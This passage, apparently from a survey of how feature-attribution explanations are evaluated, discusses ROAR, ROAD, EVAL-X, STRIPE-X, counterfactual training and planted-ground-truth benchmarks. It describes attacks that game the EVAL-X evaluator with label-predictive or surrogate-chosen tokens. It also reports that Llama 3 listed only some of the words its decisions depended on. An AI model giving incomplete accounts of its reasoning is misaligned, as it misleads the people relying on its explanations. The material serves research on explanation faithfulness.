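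The inequality alone doesn't show that blurring makes these maps worse explanations or that their better scores are unjustified, because blurring can reduce noise. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a true importance of 2, but a noisy map gives them 4 and 0, while two background pixels correctly get 1 each. The raw map ranks one of the important pixels last. Averaging each pair gives 2, 2, 1 and 1, which is the right order. The blurred map contains no new information about the model, but it improves the ranking that ROAR uses.

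Comparing random masks avoids this objection, because they contain no information about the model that blurring could bring out. On CUB-200, Song and colleagues removed 90% of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed block. Accuracy after retraining was 62.0% with scattered pixels and 5.3% with the block. By ROAR's standard, the block is a much better explanation, although both masks are equally uninformative about the model. The networks were trained and tested on the same kind of image, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the difference. The shape of the mask is therefore still a confounder when the training and test distributions match.

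This also changes what "better than random" means. The random control in the original study removed scattered pixels, which are easy to fill in. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, so part of their large lead may come from the shape of the removed areas. A fairer control would remove random areas about as solid as those removed using the map being tested.

The results from Hooker and colleagues suggest that shape isn't the whole explanation. They also kept the top-ranked 10% of pixels and removed the rest. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients then gave an accuracy of 63.25%, compared with 11.09% when only the bottom 10% remained. For Integrated Gradients the two figures were 70.38% and 68.20%, so keeping the top or the bottom of the ranking made almost no difference. A ranking that did well only because it removed solid areas should leave little information at either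 end. SmoothGrad-Squared clearly finds areas that help to identify the object. But a map that always ranked the centre of the photograph first might do so too, since photographers tend to put their subject there.

Blurriness and ROAR scores were closely related across the attribution methods, even without processing the maps. Song and colleagues measured blurriness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring scores and is low for a blurry map. In a simple linear fit, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. This is only a correlation, and better methods could happen to produce smoother maps.

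The pattern has exceptions. The processing made little difference to a squared version of Grad-CAM, probably because its maps are already coarse. A result in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to Grad-CAM maps, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards, with a rank correlation of 0.99 where −1 would have been correct. A bias toward blurry maps should have had the opposite effect, because noise makes a map less smooth. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the masks leaked information or that some of the retraining failed to converge.

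Song and colleagues also tested ROAD, a variant of ROAR that Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). ROAD takes less computation because it skips the retraining, and it fills in the removed pixels so that the shape of the mask is harder to detect. Both kinds of blurring also improved the average ROAD score in most comparisons, though the size of the effect depended on the method and dataset. All these experiments used images, and the bias may differ in text, where neighbouring words are not near-copies of each other.

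They recommend that researchers keep using ROAR but report the total variation of the maps next to the scores. This would help readers interpret recent results. In the ROAR test of Spectral Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, removing half of the pixels lowered accuracy to about 30%, well below the accuracy for rival methods. Blurring the rival maps and repeating the test would show how much of that lead depends on smoothness.

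## ROAD and EVAL-X: masks that give away the label

A network retrained on masked inputs, as in ROAR, can learn from the mask. Suppose a program explains each film review by keeping one token and hiding the rest. It keeps a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. A network trained on these explanations will predict the label almost perfectly, although punctuation has nothing to do with whether the film was good. Hsia and colleagues illustrate label leakage with this example. Label leakage occurs when the choice of features reveals the class, regardless of what those features contain.

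Leakage can raise or lower a score. A test that keeps the highlighted features and rewards correct predictions would give the punctuation program a perfect score. ROAR removes the highlighted features and rewards a drop in accuracy, so leakage lowers a map's score. Rong and colleagues describe a task in which a model has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible map ranks the object's pixels first. Removing them leaves a blank on the same side, and the retrained network can tell the answer from the blank's position. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad score.

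### Separating the mask from the features

Rong and colleagues split the result of a retraining test into parts. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Using mutual information, they show that

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the class information in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The terms on the right are:

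- I(C; x′ | M), the feature information: what the visible pixels reveal about the class to someone who already knows the mask. This is what the test should measure.
- I(C; M), the mask information: what the mask reveals on its own.
- I(C; M | x′), the mitigator: what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

If the evaluator paints every removed pixel the same colour, the image reveals the mask. The mitigator is then zero, so nothing is subtracted from the mask information. In the left-or-right task, with both sides equally likely, the result is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. This bit comes entirely from the mask and is enough to predict the class perfectly.

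To measure the leak on real photographs, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on the black-and-white masks for CIFAR-10. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for one trained on the full photographs. The masks probably trace the outlines of objects, which would make this leak a side effect of locating them. A second small network identified almost perfectly which pixels the evaluator had filled with the average colour, so the mitigator was close to zero.

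Leakage probably also explains why some ROAR curves are unexpectedly flat. For the same SmoothGrad maps, accuracy after retraining was 74.9% with the top 10% of pixels removed and 75.0% with half removed.

### Hiding the mask

ROAD, short for RemOve And Debias, fills the gaps so that the mask is hard to see. Its noisy linear imputation treats each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

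x<sub>i,j</sub> = (1/6)·(x<sub>i,j+1</sub> + x<sub>i,j−1</sub> + x<sub>i+1,j</sub> + x<sub>i−1,j</sub>) + (1/12)·(x<sub>i+1,j+1</sub> + x<sub>i−1,j+1</sub> + x<sub>i+1,j−1</sub> + x<sub>i−1,j−1</sub>).

If the four direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the four diagonal ones all have the value 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on each other, so the computer solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages.

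Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 in several ways and computed the rank correlations between the results:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
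| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining hardly changed the rankings any more, ROAD skips it. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage caused much of the earlier disagreement between removal orders, but this is doubtful. The new fill improved agreement about as much without retraining, when no network could learn to infer the label from the masks. The fill also makes the images less unfamiliar, which could explain that improvement. When they filled the gaps with a generative network, which hid the mask even better, agreement between the removal orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without it.

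The gain also did not appear on Food-101, a set of larger photographs. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement between the orders fell from 0.32 to −0.03, though with retraining it rose from −0.26 to 0.26. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. As with ROAR, blurring a map can also improve its ROAD score.

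ROAD hides which positions the evaluator removed, but not the choice of what to keep. In real reviews, full stops and commas appear in different places, so the mask alone may reveal nothing. The visible token, a full stop or a comma, still reveals the class, and under the decomposition this would count as legitimate feature information.

### EVAL-X: an evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied explainers that learn codes like this without being designed to. L2X and INVASE each train two networks together. A selector chooses a few features of the input, and a predictor classifies the input from those features. Training rewards correct predictions, so the selector can learn to predict the class itself and encode it in its choice of features.

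Jethani and colleagues proved that this can be the best solution. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature, then the optimal selector never needs more than one feature per input. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ten pixels would be enough, one for each digit. L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST with one pixel per image, while a model given whole images reached 97.8%.

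The selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin shows heart damage, a heart scan is the most informative evidence. If not, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can check the troponin result and then show only the relevant image. The choice of image reveals the result to the predictor, but a doctor reading the explanation doesn't learn that troponin mattered.

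EVAL-X tests such explanations with a separate evaluator network q, which it trains to maximise

E[log q(y | m(x, r))].

Here y is the label, r is a random mask that keeps or removes each feature based on a coin flip, and m(x, r) is the input x with the removed features hidden. After training, the evaluator receives the features the explainer selected, and the EVAL-X score is how often it predicts the right label.

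The random masks are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator can't learn a code from them. An ideal evaluator gives the probability of the label given only the visible values. If nearly all reviews contain a full stop, seeing one leaves the probability of a positive review at about 50%, so the punctuation program does no better than chance. ROAR-style retraining would miss the cheating because it trains the new network on the explainer's own masks, which lets the network learn the code.

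The results on MNIST were:

| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own explainer, and BASE-X is a version of it that trains the two networks together. REAL-X's high score is partly due to training its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does. Two radiologists also ranked the four explainers on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X's explanations are plausible, but the radiologists could not judge whether they were faithful.

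The evaluator can also face inputs outside its training distribution. It is trained on random masks, which keep about 392 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels and hardly ever fewer than 340, whereas L2X's explanations contained one pixel. The accuracy of 11.4% is close to guessing among ten digits. An ideal evaluator would get roughly that from an uninformative pixel, but so could an evaluator that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained on individual subsets of features, but nobody could run that check on all the subsets of 784 pixels.

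### Two attacks on EVAL-X

The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues used against ERASER changed the model's outputs. Against EVAL-X, they changed only the explanations. Their first attack works as follows:

1. Get the model's predicted label for the review.
2. For each token in the review, divide its frequency in training reviews with that label by its frequency in the other training reviews.
3. Present the k tokens with the highest ratios as the explanation.

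This uses no information about the model except its predicted label. These results are for film reviews, averaged over five evaluators trained with different random seeds. The model's own accuracy was 92.5%.

| Tokens shown | EVAL-X accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | ±6.4 |
| 5 | 77.6% | ±6.5 |
| 10 | 83.7% | ±5.4 |
| 20 | 89.4% | ±2.6 |
| 50 | 91.7% | ±1.2 |
| 100 | 92.4% | ±0.2 |

EVAL-X is supposed to expose encoding through a sharp fall in accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues define as a drop of 10%. By that standard, EVAL-X fails to detect the attack at ten or more tokens, although the spread suggests that some evaluators would still have caught it at ten.

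Unlike the punctuation code, these explanations use words that really do predict the label. The evaluator is right to classify a review as positive when given words that mostly occur in positive reviews. The attack therefore reveals a different weakness in EVAL-X, which doesn't measure whether the model used those words. Two models that predict the same labels for different reasons would get identical explanations from this attack, with identical scores.

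The second attack targets the evaluator directly. If attackers have the evaluator's weights, they can try the tokens of a review one at a time until one makes the evaluator output the model's label. The evaluator's accuracy then matches the model's.

Attackers who don't have the evaluator's weights can train copies of it, because the training procedure is public and uses the same data as the model. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies with different random seeds and chose tokens by majority vote. On an evaluator that the attack had never queried, accuracy was 84.0% with one token, 80.0% with ten, 87.5% with 70 and 91.0% with 100. The attack was much less reliable with a single copy. Its accuracy at ten tokens averaged 80.9%, with a spread of 13.3 points between evaluators.

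A common word can work in this attack because accuracy ignores confidence. If the evaluator is given only "the" and assigns the positive label a probability of 51%, that counts as a "positive" prediction, just as 99% would. Scoring the logarithm of the probability would remove most of this advantage, since log 0.51 is −0.67 and a 50% guess scores −0.69. The log score wouldn't help if the evaluator made confident but wrong predictions from isolated words.

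### Explaining one class at a time

Many ordinary attribution methods can leak the label too. LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients each explain the score of one class, which the user must choose. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (*Don't be fooled*, 2023) examined what happens when an evaluator chooses the true label.

Suppose that 80% of reviews containing "great" are positive, 80% of those containing "dull" are negative, and reviews containing both are evenly split. Even with the full text, nobody can classify the mixed reviews better than chance. But a method that explains the true label will highlight "great" in the positive ones and "dull" in the negative ones, so an ideal evaluator given only the highlighted word will classify every mixed review correctly. The highlighted word predicts the label better than the full review does only because the method used the label to choose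 it.

Jethani and colleagues prove that, with an ideal evaluator, this can't happen on average if the method has no access to the true label. Using the predicted label therefore solves the scoring problem, but the resulting explanation can still mislead readers. In one of their examples, a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying. A doctor who has time to read only the highlighted parts of the clinical notes could miss the evidence against that prediction.

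Their remedy is to value a set of features s by how closely it preserves the whole distribution of labels:

v(s) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x<sub>s</sub>)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For a mixed review, showing only "great" changes the probabilities from 50/50 to 80/20, giving a value of −0.22. Showing both words gives 0, the best possible value. SHAP-KL and a faster version, FastSHAP-KL, compute Shapley values from v.

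They tested the methods on recordings of heart activity, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge summaries. When they gave the methods the true label, the top features from many class-dependent methods predicted it better than the full input did. The top features from SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly predicted it less well than the full input. Each of these two methods slightly outperformed the full input on one dataset, which must be due to errors in the evaluator, since the proof rules this out for an ideal evaluator.

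With the predicted label, the new methods had no clear advantage. The tests revealed features in order of importance and scored each method by average log-probability. REAL-X was barely ahead of Grad-CAM on heart recordings (−0.068 against −0.069), and FastSHAP-KL led Integrated Gradients on retinas (−1.400 against −1.443), but LIME was slightly ahead of SHAP-KL on discharge summaries (−0.614 against −0.618).

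### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding, which is what the punctuation program does. Let v be a set of features, x<sub>v</sub> their values, and E<sub>v</sub> a variable that is 1 if the explainer selects exactly that set. An explanation encodes if the label y still depends on E<sub>v</sub> when x<sub>v</sub> is known. For example, a review that contains a full stop has a 50% chance of being positive, but if the punctuation program selects the full stop, the review is certain to be positive.

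The definition also covers hidden switches like the troponin test. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent coin flips. If x3 is 1, the label equals x1 with probability 0.9, and if x3 is 0, it equals x2 with probability 0.9. An explainer uses x3 to choose which of the other two features to show, but never shows x3. When x1 is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If we also know that the explainer selected x1, the probability rises to 0.9, so the selection adds information about the label beyond the value of x1.

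ROAR gives this explainer the best possible score, because the two remaining features reveal nothing about the label. EVAL-X, scored here by average log-probability, gives it −0.44 and gives −0.69 to an explainer that always shows x3. The second explainer is uninformative, but it can't encode the label because its selection never changes.

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But reaching that score here takes two features, x3 and the one it points to. If the explainer may show only one feature, no explanation reaches the maximum, and an encoding explanation can score highest.

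Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ, where φ is the average of I(E<sub>v</sub>; y | x<sub>v</sub>) over the explanations.

They set α to 20. In the coin-flip example, φ is 0.10, so the encoding explainer's score drops from −0.44 to about −2.5. The score of the explainer that always shows x3 stays at −0.69.

They also tested the scores on images made of four patches. Two patches showed a colour, which determined which of the other two, each a photograph of a cat or a dog, set the label. Higher is better for all three scores:

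| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position of the patch encodes the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Patch that best fits the predicted label | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

With two equally likely classes, an explanation that doesn't encode always scores at least −0.69 on STRIPE-X. All three encoding explanations score below that. REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but when Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it learned the last encoding explanation in the table.

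They then asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to classify short reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, Llama listed the right adjective but not the sentence that determined which one applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

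### Which attacks the replies stop

The punctuation code is the easiest to stop. EVAL-X already detects it if the evaluator is accurate, and STRIPE-X adds a large penalty. If each review contains one full stop and one comma, φ is 0.69, which lowers the program's score by about 14 points.

Hsia and colleagues' first attack is harder to stop. Withholding the true label has no effect, because the attack uses the predicted one. SHAP-KL would not select words this way, but a benchmark can't force competitors to use SHAP-KL, so it only helps people who want a good explanation. The attack counts as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition, and it resembles the patch that best fits the predicted label, which STRIPE-X penalised heavily.

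The penalty may nearly disappear on real text, however, because φ is computed separately for each possible selection, and a particular set of ten tokens will hardly ever occur twice. Suppose an explainer selects one word from each 1,000-word review, using 500 positions for positive reviews and the other 500 for negative ones, and varies its choice within each group. It selects any given position in only one review in a thousand, so φ falls from 0.69 to about 0.0007 and the penalty from 14 points to 0.01. If the selected words were neutral, the score would still end up just below −0.69. But the first attack selects words that predict the label, so its score is much better before the penalty, which could barely lower it.

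A larger α would help, but no single value is guaranteed to work for every encoder. Puli and colleagues' proof requires α to be greater than I(x; y)/φ, which grows without limit as φ approaches zero. For two equally likely classes, α = 20 is guaranteed to be enough only when φ is above about 0.035. Raising α also magnifies errors in estimating φ, which would penalise explanations that don't encode the label.

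The second attack exploits the evaluator's mistakes, while the proofs assume that its probabilities are exact. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an example in which the evaluator wrongly treats one noise feature as proof of a positive label and another as proof of a negative one. An explainer that picks between the two gets a perfect EVAL-X score. The STRIPE-X penalty should expose this explainer, because only two selections occur and each reveals the label. But an attack that spreads its choices over hundreds of words would again receive almost no penalty.

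## Training the model on masked inputs before testing it

ROAR and EVAL-X avoid unfamiliar inputs by measuring a different network from the one that needs explaining. Hase and colleagues instead proposed training text classifiers themselves on masked inputs, so that they learn how to respond to such inputs before anyone tests their explanations.

### What people expect the drop to mean

They proposed training on masked inputs because a model's drop in confidence on an unfamiliar input is real but depends partly on the random seed and the designer's choices. They call explanations based on such drops "socially misaligned" because people assume these explanations show what the model learned from data.

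One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a dictionary as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the evaluator replaces the word with the MASK token. Every masked input is then identical, and that input never appeared in training, so the training data don't determine what the output should be.

Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 95% chance of being positive. If one training run results in a 90% chance for MASK, masking the word lowers the prediction by 5 points. If another run results in 20%, the drop is 75 points, even though the two models may agree on every actual word. Now suppose that training also includes masked copies of the words with their original labels, and that 60% of the words are positive. The best prediction for MASK is then 60%, so the drop is 35 points in both runs. The drop now measures how much the word adds to what the model would predict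 without it.

### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues call their method counterfactual training. They double each training batch by adding a copy of every text with words hidden at random. Each copy keeps the original label and 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The label may look wrong if the deciding word is hidden, but a model that sees many such copies should learn to be less certain when the visible evidence is weak.

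Training on masked inputs lowered accuracy slightly, by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The change ranged from a gain of 0.06 points on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to a loss of 1.46 points on Evidence Inference, the dataset of clinical trial reports.

To measure the benefit, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, counterfactual training reduced the drop in accuracy by up to 22.9 points. It also made the choice of replacement much less important. For ordinary BERT models on film reviews, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the MASK token. For counterfactually trained models on SNLI, the only significant difference reported between replacements was 2.23 points.

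They then compared explanations on ordinary and retrained models, giving most methods about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. One competitor was random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. Another was their own parallel local search. It starts ten searches from random sets, proposes small changes to each, and accepts a change only if the score improves. These are some of the comprehensiveness scores, in percentage points:

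| Method | SNLI, ordinary → retrained | BoolQ, ordinary → retrained | FEVER, ordinary → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 34.0 → 43.2 | 16.8 → 12.2 | 17.8 → 13.7 |
| LIME | 82.2 → 75.3 | 52.0 → 36.3 | 33.9 → 22.1 |
| Random search | 87.4 → 84.6 | 55.8 → 31.6 | 32.5 → 18.8 |
| Parallel local search | 88.0 → 86.2 | 72.8 → 47.8 | 37.7 → 24.1 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. On sufficiency, LIME scored worse than random search in nine of ten comparisons. This is weak evidence about LIME's faithfulness, because random search optimizes the score directly and LIME doesn't.

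The lower scores after retraining are more informative. Hase and colleagues argue that high scores are easier to get on ordinary models because a search can find fragments that push their confidence to 0 or 1. The sufficiency scores on SNLI fit this argument. With random search, ordinary models were on average 1.5 points more confident given the selected words than given the full text, while retrained models were 15.4 points less confident. The retrained models' lower confidence seems more sensible, because the texts average about 25 words and some of the fragments contain only two.

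Comprehensiveness could also have fallen because retraining teaches the model to get the answer from whatever words remain, so removing the highlighted ones changes its prediction less. The scores don't show how much of the fall comes from this.

Hase and colleagues conclude that researchers can comfortably optimise explanations for these scores once the model has had counterfactual training. But an explanation with a high score may still not identify what the model used. They discuss an earlier objection, in which a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Keeping a single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", although the model counted all the 8s and 1s. They reply that the objective is at fault, not the search, and that researchers should define what it means for a model to use a feature and search for that. This is a good defence of search, but it implies that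 sufficiency is the wrong objective for finding out which digits the model counted.

### Do random masks cover the ones an explainer chooses?

Training uses random masks, but an explainer's masks are selected for their effect on the model's output. A 120-word passage, about the average length in BoolQ, has 3.7 billion possible sets of six words, and ten passes through the data include only ten masked copies of each passage. The model can still respond sensibly to sets that weren't in its training, but a search for the most extreme outputs may select those where training generalised badly.

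Hase and colleagues briefly tried training on real explanations, for example in the last pass through the data. The explanations changed as the model changed, and generating them throughout training could have required up to a thousand times as many runs of the model. Some of the resulting scores were close to those of ordinary models, which suggests that this training worked less well than training with random masks.

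In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) directly tested how well random masks match chosen ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch intact and masking each text in the other half at a random rate between 0% and 100%. Average accuracy on normal text did not fall, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two sets of artificial reasoning questions, some runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to learn the task.

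With every word masked, a sensible model should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, while the new models reached it. For partly masked texts there is no such yardstick, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF:

1. Run the model on validation texts with randomly masked words, and record the highest activation of each internal unit anywhere in each text.
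2. Mask a test text according to an attribution method, and record the same activations.
3. For each unit, calculate how unusual the new value is compared with the validation texts. This gives a p-value.
4. Combine the p-values across units, layers and test texts. A result below 5% indicates that at least some of the masked texts are out of distribution.

When attribution methods chose the masks, only the models trained on masked text passed the test consistently. Even these models failed on one set of reasoning questions when every word was masked. The researchers attribute this to the test, because its validation data included few completely masked texts.

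This is the best evidence that random masks are an adequate substitute, but Madsen and colleagues stress that no such test can prove that inputs are in distribution. MaSF also checks each unit separately before combining the results, so it could miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. In the example with four models, the input (0,1) would pass such a check because 0 and 1 are both common and only their combination is new.

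They then compared attribution methods by masking a tenth of the words at a time and recomputing the attributions after each step, as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining. The score is the average number of points by which accuracy falls below the accuracy with random masking. These are results for the smaller RoBERTa model:

| Method | SST film reviews | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 21.2 |
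| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 26.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| Leave-one-out, ignoring signs | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, ignoring signs | 13.7 | 3.0 |
| Gradient size | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | −1.3 |

Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and records the drop in the model's output. The signs of these scores help because they separate the words that support a label from those that count against it. Removing only the supporting words leaves the opposing ones. With the two best methods, average accuracy on film reviews was lower after this removal than with every word masked.

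The ranking of the methods is less certain than the gaps between their scores make it look. Beam search and leave-one-out mask words, as the test does, so the test may favour them, just as the deletion test may favour RISE. Integrated Gradients used a vector of zeros as its baseline, which the model had not been trained to treat as a missing word. Using the MASK token instead would have made the comparison fairer.

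### Testing every patch in turn

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the mismatch between training masks and test masks by not letting the explainer choose any masks. They divide each image into 16 patches and delete every patch in turn. If A<sub>m</sub> is the total attribution in patch m, the drop in the model's logit for the target class is

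d<sub>m</sub> = f(x) − f(x without patch m).

The score for an image is the rank correlation between A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>16</sub> and d<sub>1</sub>, …, d<sub>16</sub>. The in-domain single-deletion score is the average of these correlations over all images.

Before the test, the model is fine-tuned on a set of images, half of them intact and half missing one randomly chosen patch, so training and testing use the same masks in the same proportions. The patch is chosen independently of the image and its class, so the mask information I(C; M) is zero and the position of the blank can't leak the label.

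Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. These are some of the scores for ResNet-50 before and after the fine-tuning:

| Method | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients from random noise | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Integrated Gradients from zeros | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
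| Gradient size | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on the original model, and Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline ranked first on the fine-tuned one, though the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.89. The test replaced patches with zeros, so a matching baseline does not explain why Integrated Gradients with random noise came first.

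Even the best method had a correlation of only about 0.25. BagNet-33, an image classifier designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.797 with its own attributions. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small regions, so deleting a patch should have roughly the effect that its attributions predict.

The ranking hardly depended on the replacement value. Zeros gave nearly the same order as random values (a correlation of 0.99) and blur (0.96), as long as the fine-tuning used the same replacement as the test. This is much more stable than what Picard and colleagues found for deletion scores, though deleting one patch at a time also changes the image far less.

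Matching training exactly to testing limits the score to single deletions of fairly large patches. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, as in the OR model, deleting just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. A finer grid doesn't help much either. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

### Is it still the same model?

The main objection is that fine-tuning creates a new model, while the user wanted an explanation of the original. In the example with four models, one model uses only x1. Counterfactual training sometimes masks x1 and still trains the model to give the right answer, so the model has to learn to use x2. Afterwards, masking x1 no longer lowers its output. This result is accurate for the new model but not for the original, which depended entirely on x1.

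Hesse and colleagues checked how much fine-tuning had changed their models. The original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 differed by 0.049 on average in their confidence in the target class, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The Grad-CAM maps of the two ResNet-50s were also much more alike. A second ResNet-50 trained with another random seed would have been a stricter comparison, since VGG-16 has a different design.

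Another result shows that fine-tuning changed the models. Deleting the patch whose loss hurt accuracy most in each image left ResNet-50 with 41.9% accuracy before fine-tuning and 54.0% after it. The model may have learned to ignore the blank square, which is the purpose of the fine-tuning. It may also have learned to use evidence elsewhere in the image that it had not needed before, in which case its explanations should change too. Accuracy can't separate these two effects, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM lost its lead because the test improved or because the model changed.

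The objection no longer applies if the developer deploys the model that was trained on masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues insist on this, and accept that their method therefore cannot explain a model already built without such training. A company developing a new classifier can reasonably accept the small loss of accuracy, but the method is no use to an auditor examining somebody else's model.

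*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* moves masking to the start of training. It introduces Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked words, with anywhere from 0% to 100% of the words masked. The model that people use has therefore already learned to treat MASK as missing information. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

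Steerling's word attributions come from Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from the MASK token to the real word. Only the two ends of that path are in the training distribution, although the paper describes the whole path that way. The points in between blend the vectors for MASK and the word, and the masking procedure never produces such blends. Replacing a word with MASK and measuring the drop in the model's output would stay within the training distribution. Most language models predict the next word and have no trained MASK token, so even this simpler test would require developers to train them differently.

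### Rewriting the text instead

The gap-filling test of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leaves the model under test unchanged and instead trains a second language model, the editor, on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked. The editor receives the masked text and the label, and learns to restore the original. In the test, they mask the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and give the editor the tested model's second-choice label, so that the editor fills the gaps with words that fit that label. They start with the top 10% of the tokens and add 10% at a time until the tested model's prediction changes or half the text is masked.

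The attribution methods ranked similarly with three different editors. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, cruder replacements such as deletion or a MASK token gave rankings that agreed poorly with each other.

For a copy of Gemma trained to classify film reviews, selecting tokens by gradient size required the fewest changes with one of the editors, at 33.5% of the tokens on average, compared with 44.6% for random selection and 45.7% for Integrated Gradients. This comparison may be unfair to Integrated Gradients, because it averaged only five gradients along each path and started from a vector of zeros.

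For the instruction-following model, no method consistently beat random selection on news articles. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution methods generally work less well on models not trained for the specific task. The editor could also explain this result. If its new words can change the prediction almost anywhere in the text, replacing random words will work about as well as replacing the important ones.

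## Tests with a planted ground truth

An evaluator can build the right answer into the data instead of hiding features. For example, they can add a watermark to every training image with a positive label, train a model, and check whether attribution maps highlight the watermark. The test images contain the same watermark, so they resemble the images the model was trained on.

This only works if the model uses the watermark. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. An attribution map should describe the model, but the evaluator directly controls only the data. Researchers have tried several ways to make sure the model uses what they planted.

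### Objects pasted on scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compared two models that use different parts of the same images. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each combination of object and scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, so dog pixels should matter far more to the first.

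Because every object appears equally often in every scene, the scene contains no information about the object. Yang and Kim also checked the trained models. Removing the objects reduced the object model to guessing but did not lower the scene model's accuracy. When the scenes were painted grey, the scene model failed and the object model stayed accurate. Grey backgrounds are out-of-distribution, which might explain the scene model's failure but not the object model's accuracy.

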